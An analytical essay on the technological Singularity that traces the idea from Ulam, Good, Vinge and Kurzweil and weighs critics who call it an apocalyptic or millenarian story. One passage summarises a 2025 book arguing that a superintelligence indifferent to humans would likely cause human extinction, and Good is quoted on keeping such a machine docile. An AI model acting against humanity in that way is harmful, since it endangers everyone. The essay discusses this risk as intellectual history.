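# The technological Singularity as a story: the charge of apocalyptic and teleological thinking, and the replies

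## What the Singularity is and what critics mean by calling it a story

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. Advocates present it as a forecast about technology. Some critics think it works more like a religious story about the end of the world that engineers now tell with computers in the place of God. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, because people use "Singularity" for at least three different claims.

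### How the idea developed

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity.

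Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. It is a paraphrase from memory, with no date and no argument, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam also recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and that he turned out to be wrong.

The argument about machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good wrote that the explosion would transform society "in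 an unimaginable way" (extracts on organism.earth). He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good called the explosion unquestionable, but in the passage he gave no reason to think that each machine would improve on the last by enough, or quickly enough, to keep the process going. He was not mainly writing prophecy. He gave about four pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and most of the remaining fifty or so to memory, meaning and how assemblies of nerve cells might represent them. But he was already using religious language. He opened his summary by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine soon, and closed it with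 the guess that Man will construct "the deus ex machina in his own image".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, named the event. According to his annotated list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first printed piece on the Singularity appeared in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he presented the essay that spread the idea, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.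 Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, but judging from Ulam's sentence, he thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind.

A colleague had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a prediction of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely. So Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what people would see if it was not coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and there would be very powerful machines but no runaway.

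Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) broadened the claim and gave a more exact timetable. It defines the Singularity, as quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil bases his prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress, rather than the hundred that linear extrapolation would predict. He expects human-level hardware and software by 2029, and he has a bet that a computer will by then pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanging written messages with a machine and a person cannot tell which is which. He predicts the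 Singularity for 2045, and he kept both dates when he returned to the subject in 2024.

### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, sorted these ideas into three schools in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). Each school has a fairly modest core claim and an ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
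|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the present | Nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a mind takes one at least as clever | Vinge |
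| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines. That prediction contradicts the event horizon claim that no one can predict what happens after such machines arrive. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim that progress should leave the old curve once machines are doing the research.

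The strong claim of the explosion school has a simple mathematical core, and Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then yields a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2; if it is 0.9, it never exceeds 10. Once *k* passes 1 the sum has no ceiling, and only physical limits would stop the process. This is the gap in Good's paragraph, put as a number. (How fast the explosion goes is a further question, which depends on how long each round takes.)

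Because the claims differ, an objection to one may not affect the others. Evidence that chips have stopped improving on schedule would seriously undermine Kurzweil's dates, and Vinge's too, since Vinge based his on the hardware trend. It would do much less damage to Good's argument, which requires a machine that can design better machines but does not depend on how regularly chips improve. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, took this position. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting new insight, and it did not claim to know when the explosion would occur. Conversely, if research gets harder faster than researchers get smarter, *k* stays below 1 and the explosion fizzles, but technology may go on accelerating for other reasons.

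A different objection to the event horizon is that we can know something about the results of a cleverer mind's choices even if we can't predict the choices themselves. A weak chess player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, but can predict quite confidently who will win. Vinge did not stick to absolute unpredictability either, since his essay goes on to describe superhuman minds that communicate at variable bandwidth and can copy and merge parts of themselves.

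Advocates have since narrowed the explosion claim further. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat intelligence as an agent's capacity to steer the world efficiently towards what it prefers, across many domains. Their version of the claim does not rely on consciousness, so an argument that machines cannot be conscious does not refute it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the feedback into loops for software, chip technology and chip production. If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, the three loops together might.

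People still confuse the different senses of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in the same remarks called it part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, though a reader could mistake this for a claim that machines were already improving themselves beyond human control.

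Yudkowsky also listed, with some irritation, a fourth meaning, which he called Apocalyptism. It consists of a rumour that some nerds expect a vague, enormous event, followed by the verdict that this is "geek religion". He thought people arrived at it by reading a blog post about a newspaper article. His mockery does not answer the critics who know the literature well. His objection to some other definitions is more useful. One defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down, and Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to follow from that. He argued that a thesis needs an argument with premises separate from its conclusion, and that a definition alone is not a thesis.

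### A forecast and a narrative of the same event

Vinge's claim can be stated as a forecast or as a narrative. A forecast here means a claim with a date or a condition attached, so that events can show it to be wrong. A narrative orders events into a beginning, a turning point and an end, and gives them a meaning.

As a forecast it says that by the end of 2030 there will very probably be an intelligence greater than any human's, whether in a computer, a network or an altered brain. If 2031 begins without one, the claim has gone badly. (Vinge said only that he would be surprised, so a miss would count against him without strictly refuting him.)

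Told as a narrative, the Singularity begins with humans, who for a hundred thousand years were the cleverest creatures on Earth and made tools to serve them. The tools grew cleverer. Soon they will wake, and on that day the human era will end and another will begin, as far above ours as ours is above the animals'.

The second version makes the same prediction as the first but drops the date. It also presents the whole human past as preparation for a single turning point, after which a new age begins. No observation in 2031 could count against this story. If the machines have not woken by then, someone telling it can say they will wake later. Vinge's essay contains both versions, sometimes on the same page.

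So calling the Singularity a narrative does not refute it. Almost any forecast can be told as a story, including ones about pensions or sea levels, and that does not make its numbers wrong. The critic has to show that the forecast relies on the story where it should rely on evidence. Kurzweil's date of 2045 seems to be an example. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that he ties the date to the moment when the hardware produced is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. But if human-level machines arrive around 2029, the developments he expects in the early 2030s should already be disruptive enough, and it is unclear what further event 2045 is supposed to mark. His phrase "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, doesn't settle it. Because he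 gives an exact year without an exact event, 2045 could pass with both sides claiming to have been right.

Good's argument raises the opposite difficulty. His predicted date was wrong, but his main claim was that if there is an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion follows, and a missed date doesn't refute that. Making a conditional claim is legitimate, and many sound claims are conditional, but it also means the idea can survive any number of failed dates. A critic may fairly ask an advocate what would count against the conditional itself. One answer would be a measured *k* that stays below 1.

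Some critics want to set aside the question of whether the Singularity idea is true. The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's picture is accurate misunderstands prophecy, and that the idea is valuable mainly as an expression of the hopes and anxieties of its age. It may well express them, but Kurzweil has also bet on 2029, and that claim can turn out false. Treating it only as a symptom of the age mocks him, but it also excuses him from being judged on whether he was right.

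### The three charges

Critics who call the Singularity a story usually make one or more of three claims. The first is that the story is apocalyptic, because in it an imminent, total transformation ends the present order and begins another. The second is that it is teleological, because it explains the past (in Kurzweil's version, a sequence of six epochs) by the end towards which it is heading. The third is that its central character, information, does not exist without minds to interpret it.

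Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, is the critic who combined all three. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called cybernetic totalism, the view that patterns of information are the ultimate account of reality, including people. He listed six beliefs, the last being that computers would soon overwhelm everything else on Earth. He called this expectation an eschatology, a doctrine about the final state of humanity or the world, and also accused the outlook of "historical predestination". Ten years later, in *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt from his book *You Are Not a Gadget*, he compared the Singularity to the Rapture, the American evangelical belief that God will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven. He also found a new "manifest destiny" in Silicon Valley and insisted that bits "don't mean anything without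 a cultured person to interpret them".

Lanier credits von Neumann with proposing the Singularity as an apocalyptic idea, which goes further than Ulam's sentence supports. He is less dismissive than the comparison with the Rapture suggests. He accepts that minds may well develop into something higher over thousands or millions of years, and he hopes they do. He calls the belief that this will happen soon fanaticism, because people who hold it may stop designing technology for the humans who are here now.

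Kurzweil answered Lanier's manifesto in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and accepted at least one of its six objections, the one against treating subjective experience as unreal or unimportant. In 2000 Lanier also expected technology to bring huge and sudden changes in the near future but, unlike Kurzweil, he held that "whatever happens will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things".

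## How closely the Singularity matches religious ideas of the end of the world

Lanier called the Singularity an eschatology, the broadest of three nested terms that scholars of religion use. Svenungsson (2022), in *Millenarianism*, uses eschatology for any doctrine about the last things. She treats apocalypticism as a kind of eschatology whose believers think that history follows a fixed course, that the present age is about to reach a crisis, and that good will then triumph over evil. Millenarianism is narrower still because it adds a period of peace on earth before the final judgment. Christians get the idea from chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation, in which people who died for their faith come back to life and reign with Christ for a thousand years.

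The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for revelation and originally named a kind of text. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that it properly means a written account of something God has disclosed. It means the end of the world only in popular use. In the strict sense, nobody in this debate has written an apocalypse, since Vinge and Kurzweil claim to have got their dates from trends in hardware rather than from divine revelation.

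Many scholars now apply these words to movements that have no god. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), an entry in a reference work on such movements, uses a working definition that covers belief in the destruction or "radical transformation" of the existing social order. It includes secular cases, especially ones that borrow religious themes. By this definition, most versions of the Singularity are apocalyptic. But the entry also includes Cold War rhetoric, present-day reporting on climate change and the novels of H. G. Wells, who was an atheist. Because the term covers so much, applying it to the Singularity tells us little about the Singularity in particular, and the comparison needs a stricter test.

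### Cohn's marks and Geraci's marks

Norman Cohn, a British historian, supplied one such test. He interrogated members of the SS in Vienna after the Second World War, and came to think that many of the crimes of totalitarian regimes depended on ideological fanaticism, according to *Norman Cohn*, in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) he traced heretical and revolutionary sects across northern and central Europe from the eleventh century to the sixteenth. Cohn called a movement millenarian if its members expected a salvation with five features, which Allan (1971), in *A Theoretical and Comparative Analysis of the Development of Millennial Movements*, quotes from the 1970 edition:

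- collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group;
- terrestrial: it happens on this earth and not in heaven;
- imminent: it comes both soon and suddenly;
- total: it makes life on earth perfect, where a mere improvement would not count;
- miraculous: supernatural agencies bring it about or help to.

The Panacea Society, a small English sect, is an example of a close match. Mabel Barltrop and three followers started it in 1919, and its members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford. According to Geraci and Robinson, the last member, Ruth Kline, spent most of her life waiting for Jesus to return. She believed that some seventy dead Panaceans were waiting on Uranus, and that they and she would then live with him in Bedford for ever. Kline died in 2012. The society became a charity, which set up CenSAMM, a research centre on apocalyptic and millenarian movements.

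Later scholars have relaxed Cohn's list. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) reports that Catherine Wessinger's now influential definition allows the salvation to be heavenly, earthly or both. She also counts secular groups, such as those that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Most movements reserve the millennium for their own members, but Allan notes that a few expect non-believers to share in it too.

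Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the ideas of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who argued from the late 1970s that people would be able to copy their minds into machines. Geraci finds four features in their books. Both writers divide the world into mind and body, with machines on the side of mind. They feel alienated from the body, because brains learn slowly and then die. They expect a new world of computation to fix this. They also expect people to upload their minds and live in that world without their old bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares these ideas with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, in which God defeats evil, founds a pure kingdom and gives the saved "glorified, angelic bodies" to live in it.

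Geraci drew up his list by reading Moravec and Kurzweil alongside those texts, so it is unsurprising that Kurzweil's work has all four marks. The list is more informative when applied to authors he did not use to make it.

### The marks applied to four forecasts

Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, summarises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as arguing that building a superintelligence would almost inevitably lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an advanced AI to growing an organism whose eventual nature nobody can predict. In their account, the machine would have no use for people, much as builders have no use for the ants on a building site, and it need not hate them. The book ends with a call for a worldwide halt to AI development.

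| Mark | Good (1965) | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2005) | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Partly: human survival depends on the machine, but there is no group of the faithful | Partly: it affects everyone and promises rescue to nobody | Partly: open to people in general, believers or not | No: everyone dies |
| Earthly | Yes | Yes | At first, then in virtual worlds and across the universe | No salvation anywhere |
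| Imminent | Partly: more likely than not within the century | Yes: within thirty years | Soon, but by many small steps | Conditional on someone building it |
| Total | Partly: "unimaginable" change, but no promise of perfection | Partly: the human era ends, for better or worse | Close: an end to ageing and death, with new dangers | Total ruin |
| Miraculous | No | No | No, though he calls evolution spiritual | No |
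| Mind divided from body | No: he looks for meaning in nerve cells | No: a better brain is one of his four routes | Yes: a mind is a pattern that can leave its body | No |
| Alienation from the body | No | No | Yes | No: they want human life to go on |
| New world | Barely described | Yes: a post-human era | Yes: the universe "wakes up" | None for people |
| Purified bodies | No | Partly: minds that can copy and merge | Yes: uploading | No |

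Kurzweil comes closest, matching the religious texts in detail as well as in outline. He and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern in the brain and not a particular body, so a good enough copy would be that person. On this view people could be immortal, because a copy can outlive the body and be copied again. The dead could also be resurrected, and Geraci reports that both men expect future minds to simulate them closely enough to bring them back. The sequence of events is similar too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on the old earth for a thousand years before God makes a new one. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to produce a paradise on earth first and to replace biological life afterwards. It is fair to compare an author who promises eternal life, the return of the dead and a new body to a religious writer, and Kurzweil himself has called the work a "spiritual quest".

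Even so, Kurzweil leaves out justice, which mattered a great deal to apocalyptic writers. Revelation ends with the martyrs vindicated and the unsaved in a lake of fire. Cohn studied millenarian sects because many of them wanted to purify the world by killing a class of people they saw as agents of evil. Kurzweil's account has no judgment and no wicked people to punish. He wants to get rid of slow learning, forgetting and death. A critic can reasonably say that death and ignorance have taken the place of evil in his account, but this interpretation leaves out the desire to kill a class of people, which worried Cohn most. Readers who hear "millenarian" may not notice the omission.

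Taken literally, Cohn's fifth mark, the miracle, does not fit any of the four forecasts. In another version of the list, Cohn required believers to consciously regard the agencies involved as supernatural, and none of these authors does. The usual reply is that a superintelligence would do what believers expect of a god, but that would not make it miraculous, since vaccines also do what people once prayed for and are not miracles.

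I. J. Good hardly fits either list. He used religious vocabulary, but he described no paradise or escape from the body, and he made the whole benefit conditional on the machine being docile. He therefore seems apocalyptic if judged by his vocabulary, but not if judged by the structure of his argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book lacks most of the marks for a different reason. It describes an end of the world with no salvation after it. Cohn's faithful survive to enjoy the new order, and the saved in Revelation reign in it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account nobody survives, and agreeing with them improves a reader's chances only if enough people agree to stop the machine from being built.

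The religion scholar Wessinger distinguishes catastrophic millennialism, in which the present order must perish before a better one can replace it, from progressive millennialism, in which people work to improve the world gradually. CenSAMM reports that she also lists an avertive type, whose believers think the right human response can prevent the catastrophe. Kurzweil looks progressive, and Yudkowsky and Soares look avertive. But anyone who warns of a preventable disaster also looks avertive, including people who are right. The category was also meant for movements that expect collective salvation if the disaster is averted, whereas a halt to AI development would only leave people where they are now.

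Yudkowsky's career suggests that the marks do pick out something. Mareš recalls that in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky described reaching the Singularity as the "interim meaning of life" and wanted people to bring it about faster. He looked forward to a world without disease, violence or death. That essay would score far higher on both lists than the 2025 book does. In 1996 he believed that people would build machines far cleverer than themselves. He still thinks they can, but he has given up the belief in salvation, which shows that a person can hold the forecast without it.

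### The Rapture of the nerds

The best-known religious comparison is the mocking phrase "the rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a comic novel in 2012. Lanier makes the comparison more seriously. He grew up in rural New Mexico, where gas stations and hardware stores often displayed paintings of the Rapture that showed cars crashing because their virtuous drivers had just gone up to heaven. He writes that Singularity books are as common in computer science departments as Rapture pictures are in evangelical bookstores.

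Lanier's main claim is that the two events "can never be verified by the living". In the Singularity, as he describes it, people either die in the flesh and carry on as conscious software, or disappear in an instant before a new superconsciousness takes over the Earth. Nobody still living an ordinary human life could say whether the believers had been right.

This isn't true even of the Rapture. In the paintings Lanier describes, the other motorists are alive and can see that the driver's seats are empty.

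Whether living people could verify the Singularity depends on the version. Lanier himself retells one that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used to tell over dinner in the early 1980s. In it, robots build slightly better robots, each generation arrives sooner than the last, and one day superintelligent robots suddenly rule the Earth. People alive at the time would notice that. They could also check Good's claim by watching whether machines that design machines produce faster and faster improvement, and Vinge's by seeing whether a machine outdoes the best humans at everything they do. Because Vinge set a limit of 2030, they could also tell if his prediction had failed.

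Lanier's argument is stronger when applied to uploading. Suppose a woman has her brain scanned and her body dies, and a program then talks to her friends exactly as she used to. The friends can test the program's memory and its jokes, but they can't establish that it feels anything, or that she has survived in it. Kurzweil (2001) had already granted the premise Lanier needs in *One Half of an Argument*, where he wrote that no device could definitively detect subjective experience unless its makers had built philosophical assumptions into it. The same limit applies to everyone's knowledge of other people's minds, and we don't usually call it a religious belief that our friends are conscious. But believing in uploading also means believing that a person can survive the death of her body.

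Sudden extinction is the other case in which Lanier is literally right, since no one would be left to confirm it. But that matters less than whether people can test the steps that are supposed to lead to the disaster. No one would be left to confirm the impact of a large enough asteroid either, yet astronomers can still calculate its orbit beforehand.

Lanier also claims that believing the event is near changes what people work on. He fears that technologists may neglect people alive now, just as someone who expects the Rapture soon may see little point in fixing the problems of this life. Yudkowsky and Soares are an exception, since their fear has made them campaigners. UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse Now* also describes research that challenges the simple idea that apocalyptic believers care less about the future.

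### Why the idea is popular

Geraci is more interested in why so many people find Moravec and Kurzweil convincing than in whether they are right. He thinks they convince people because apocalyptic beliefs already pervade Western culture, above all in the United States. Almost all of these writers reject the God of Judaism and Christianity, but they use Jewish and Christian themes of salvation, and Geraci thinks this gives their books cultural authority.

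Geraci documents the popularity of Apocalyptic AI well. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers with a circulation of more than 385,000, ran a special report on the Singularity, although most contributors thought it was far off or impossible. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. In a survey that Geraci advertised on robotics websites, 30 percent of the enthusiasts who answered had read at least one of the Apocalyptic AI books.

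None of these figures establishes the cause. People who answer a survey on a robotics website are likely to read about robots whatever their religion. One test of Geraci's explanation would be whether readers with a religious upbringing found the books more convincing than other readers did. He would also have to rule out a simpler explanation, that computers had been improving very fast for decades and people drew their own conclusions from that.

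Geraci's contrast with Japan is better evidence. In Shinto, Japan's native religion, sacred power can live in trees, rivers and manufactured objects, and in the early days of industrial robots some factories had Shinto priests perform rituals to welcome them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. So people can be enthusiastic, even religious, about robots without expecting to leave their bodies or see the present world end. This supports his broader point that religion affects how a society receives a technology. The comparison can't show that Christianity explains the sales of Kurzweil's books, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci calls the research on Japan tentative.

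Other critics compare Kurzweil with the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, who divided history into three phases, belonging to the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Svenungsson explains that Joachim broke with seven hundred years of tradition by placing the final age of peace inside history, after a short reign of the Antichrist, and he thought the transition was imminent. Critics have matched the first two of Kurzweil's six epochs, physics and the beginnings of life, with the Father; the next two, brains and technology, with the Son; and the last two, the merging of people with machines and the spread of intelligence through the universe, with the Spirit. In this comparison, superintelligence takes the place of Joachim's spiritual knowledge.

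Some of this comparison is forced. Anyone can sort six stages into three pairs, and Joachim's first age concerns the priesthood of ancient Israel, which has little to do with physics. But both men placed the perfected age within history and thought it was close.

The critics who draw this parallel also object that Kurzweil and his allies have taken over the Christian assumption of a single future for all humanity, and so leave no room for cultures that understand intelligence and spirit differently. They would prefer many local stories about AI, which they call polytheistic. Their objection is to who gets to imagine the future, so it doesn't depend on the details of the parallel and would still apply if Kurzweil's dates turned out to be correct. In the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduce, Syed Mustafa Ali makes a similar complaint about Geraci's own account of Apocalyptic AI, which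 he argues misses the history and politics of race and colonialism.

### The Singularity as a "cybercultural myth"

Mareš, who studies cyberculture, offers the broadest of these readings. He calls the Singularity a "cybercultural myth", using "myth" as the historian of religion Mircea Eliade did, to mean a living symbolic experience that lifts people out of everyday life towards the sacred. He doesn't mean that the Singularity is false. He finds four motifs in its story: a prophet predicts it, humans lose their special position, humanity is transformed, and a posthuman salvation follows.

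Mareš develops the transformation most. Anthropologists call a phase liminal when a person has stopped being one thing but has not yet become another, as happens midway through a rite of passage. Mareš thinks the Singularity puts the whole human species in that position. He also argues that the hopeful version, which he calls "AI paradise", and the frightening one, the "cyber-apocalypse", depend on each other. Each makes the other more believable, because a machine powerful enough to end disease is also powerful enough to end humanity, and vice versa.

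Mareš's account counts forecasts of both salvation and extinction as the myth. This gives it an advantage over the lists of Cohn and Geraci, because it covers Yudkowsky and Soares and helps explain how Yudkowsky could move from one version to the other. But the account is so broad that it is hard to think of a forecast about superhuman machines that it would exclude. Mareš also expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two extremes but gives no reason for this, and one of the extremes might be right.

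Mareš is inconsistent about whether accuracy matters. He writes that what counts is how the story functions, not whether the Singularity will occur. Yet he also calls Vinge's thirty-year prediction "remarkably prescient" given the appearance of ChatGPT. Here he is judging the prediction's accuracy, and his judgment is generous, because Vinge predicted intelligence greater than any human's and the first ChatGPT did not have it.

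### Two replies

In his manifesto, Lanier called the expected event "an eschatological cataclysm". Kurzweil replied that he saw it as a continuation of evolution, "neither utopian nor dystopian". He wrote that advanced technology might end poverty and much human suffering, but would also bring profound new problems and dangers. He also denied that any particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable.

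If we take Kurzweil at his word, his view lacks Cohn's mark of totality, which requires perfection. His reply does not rule out Geraci's marks, because someone can expect new dangers and still want to leave his body behind. It also fits poorly with the next paragraph of the same essay, where he says that evolution produces ever more intelligence, beauty and love, that people have described God as having these qualities without limit, and that evolution is therefore moving in "a spiritual direction". Geraci notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book refers to the need for a new religion. Kurzweil rejects the suggestion that he is waiting for a catastrophe or a perfect world, but he does not really deny the resemblance to religious ideas.

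Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, accepts most of the charge. James Hughes was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, recommended the essay as excellent. Hughes agrees that talk of technological utopias and disasters often follows millennial patterns, but he objects to dismissing all of it as millennial hysteria. He finds the same patterns across cultures and in secular politics, including revolutionary socialism and fascism. Each type of millennial pattern has its typical errors, such as overestimating a catastrophic risk, underestimating it, or becoming fatalistic about it. Hughes thinks that anyone who knows these biases can separate a sound assessment of a risk from its "psycho-cultural baggage".

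Christian premillenarians believe that Christ will begin a thousand years of peace, whereas postmillenarians believe that he will come at the end of them. Postmillenarians therefore have a reason to start building a better world now, while premillenarians may decide to wait. People who think superintelligence will solve every problem when it arrives differ in the same way from those who think the outcome depends on what engineers and governments do first. Millennial thinking can be useful if it gets people to examine a real danger and act on it, though it may also lead them to misjudge how large the danger is.

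Hughes had a stake in this conclusion, since critics were calling his own movement millenarian. But if his argument is right, critics who point out a resemblance would also have to say which kind of millennial thinking a forecaster shows, and whether it is likely to have made the forecast too hopeful or too grim.

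## Whether a religious origin counts against a forecast

Some critics say that the idea of the Singularity developed from religious belief as well as resembling it, and a few conclude that governments can therefore worry about it less. Whether it developed that way is a question for historians, and the claim is partly true. The conclusion about governments needs a further argument, because ideas with religious origins sometimes turn out to be correct.

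### Influence and likeness

The historian of technology David Noble made the broadest claim of religious descent. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he traced the Western drive to advance science to early beliefs that the apocalypse was near and that by increasing their knowledge people could recover what Adam lost in Eden. His examples run from medieval monks through Isaac Newton to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. The essay *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes him as meaning this "literally and historically", not just as a remark that technology now has its own priests and rituals. In his chapter on AI, he argued that a wish for godlike, bodiless intelligence, as a step towards personal immortality, often inspired the research.

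Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suspected that Noble had cause and effect the wrong way round. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, he pointed out that the horse collar, better glass-making and the spread of windmills came before Joachim of Fiore, the monk who expected knowledge to increase as the end approached. In a Christian society, people who wanted new technology had to show that true religion supported it, or others might suspect them of worldliness or even magic. Barnes concluded that people justify technology in religious terms only in religious times. He also complained that Noble never says what proportion of the engineers, biologists and funders he describes connected their work with their faith.

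The early inventions show that technology could advance without Joachim's prophecy, but they can't rule out that the prophecy had an effect later. The complaint about proportions is harder to answer, because when nearly everyone is Christian, Christian language in an inventor's papers is very weak evidence of why he invented anything.

Russian cosmism is another proposed ancestor. Its founder, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), taught that humanity's common task was to bring all its dead back to life by scientific means and to settle other worlds. Kurzweil and Moravec have strikingly similar hopes, but the similarity doesn't establish that either man got them from Fyodorov. Even in Russia, the influence may have run the other way. In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger (2021)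 describes a project by the Russian billionaire Dmitry Itskov to move human personalities into computers by 2045, and says that Kurzweil's forecasts strongly influenced it.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, is the best candidate for a religious ancestor of the Singularity idea. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he argued that evolution moves towards ever greater complexity and consciousness until it reaches a divine unity he called the Omega Point. He finished the book in the late 1930s, but the Catholic Church forbade him to publish it, and it appeared only in 1955, the year he died. In *Theologies of Information*, an essay for *Cabinet* magazine, Wiley (2017) compares Teilhard's six stages with Kurzweil's six epochs and finds that they match almost perfectly.

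| Teilhard's stage | Kurzweil's epoch | How close |
|---|---|---|
| The earth forms | Physics and chemistry | Loose: one planet, against all matter |
| Life | Biology | Close |
| Brains | Brains | Close |
| Humankind | Technology | Fairly close |
| A web of thought around the earth | People merge with their machines | Loose: Teilhard's stage began with human consciousness, Kurzweil's lies ahead |
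| Cosmic consciousness, in Christ | The universe "wakes up" | Close, apart from Christ |

Both texts put life before brains, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because life did come first and any summary of natural history will use that order. A shared detail that the subject did not require, such as the waking universe, is better evidence. Scholars look for such details, including shared mistakes, when they want to show that one text borrowed from another.

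Kurzweil's 2005 book never mentions Teilhard in some six hundred pages. Wiley considers this "all the more telling", since Teilhard's name was appearing in *Wired* and in popular books about technology in the 1990s, and Kurzweil could hardly have missed it. But we would also expect an author who had not used Teilhard to leave him out. A mention of Teilhard would have counted as a sign of influence too, so on this reasoning nothing Kurzweil wrote could have counted against his having been influenced.

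Krüger has better evidence, because he follows the idea through writers who named their sources. In 1986 the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler identified the final state of the universe with Teilhard's Omega Point. Tipler developed the comparison in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), where the Omega Point is God and people survive the death of the sun inside gigantic computers. According to Krüger, Kurzweil then took from Tipler the idea that intelligence will colonise the whole universe and culminate in God. (In this article he asserts that last link in a sentence and cites his own longer book for it.)

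If Krüger is right, Teilhard indirectly influenced Kurzweil's idea of the sixth epoch, but that influence did not produce the forecast of superhuman machines. The writers who make that forecast mostly trace it to I. J. Good, who had worked under Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Krüger attributes Kurzweil's confidence in a law of progress mainly to the Enlightenment. French writers such as Fontenelle and Condorcet held that progress was necessary, and the historian Edward Gibbon wrote that it had been "infinitely slow in the beginning" and then kept accelerating.

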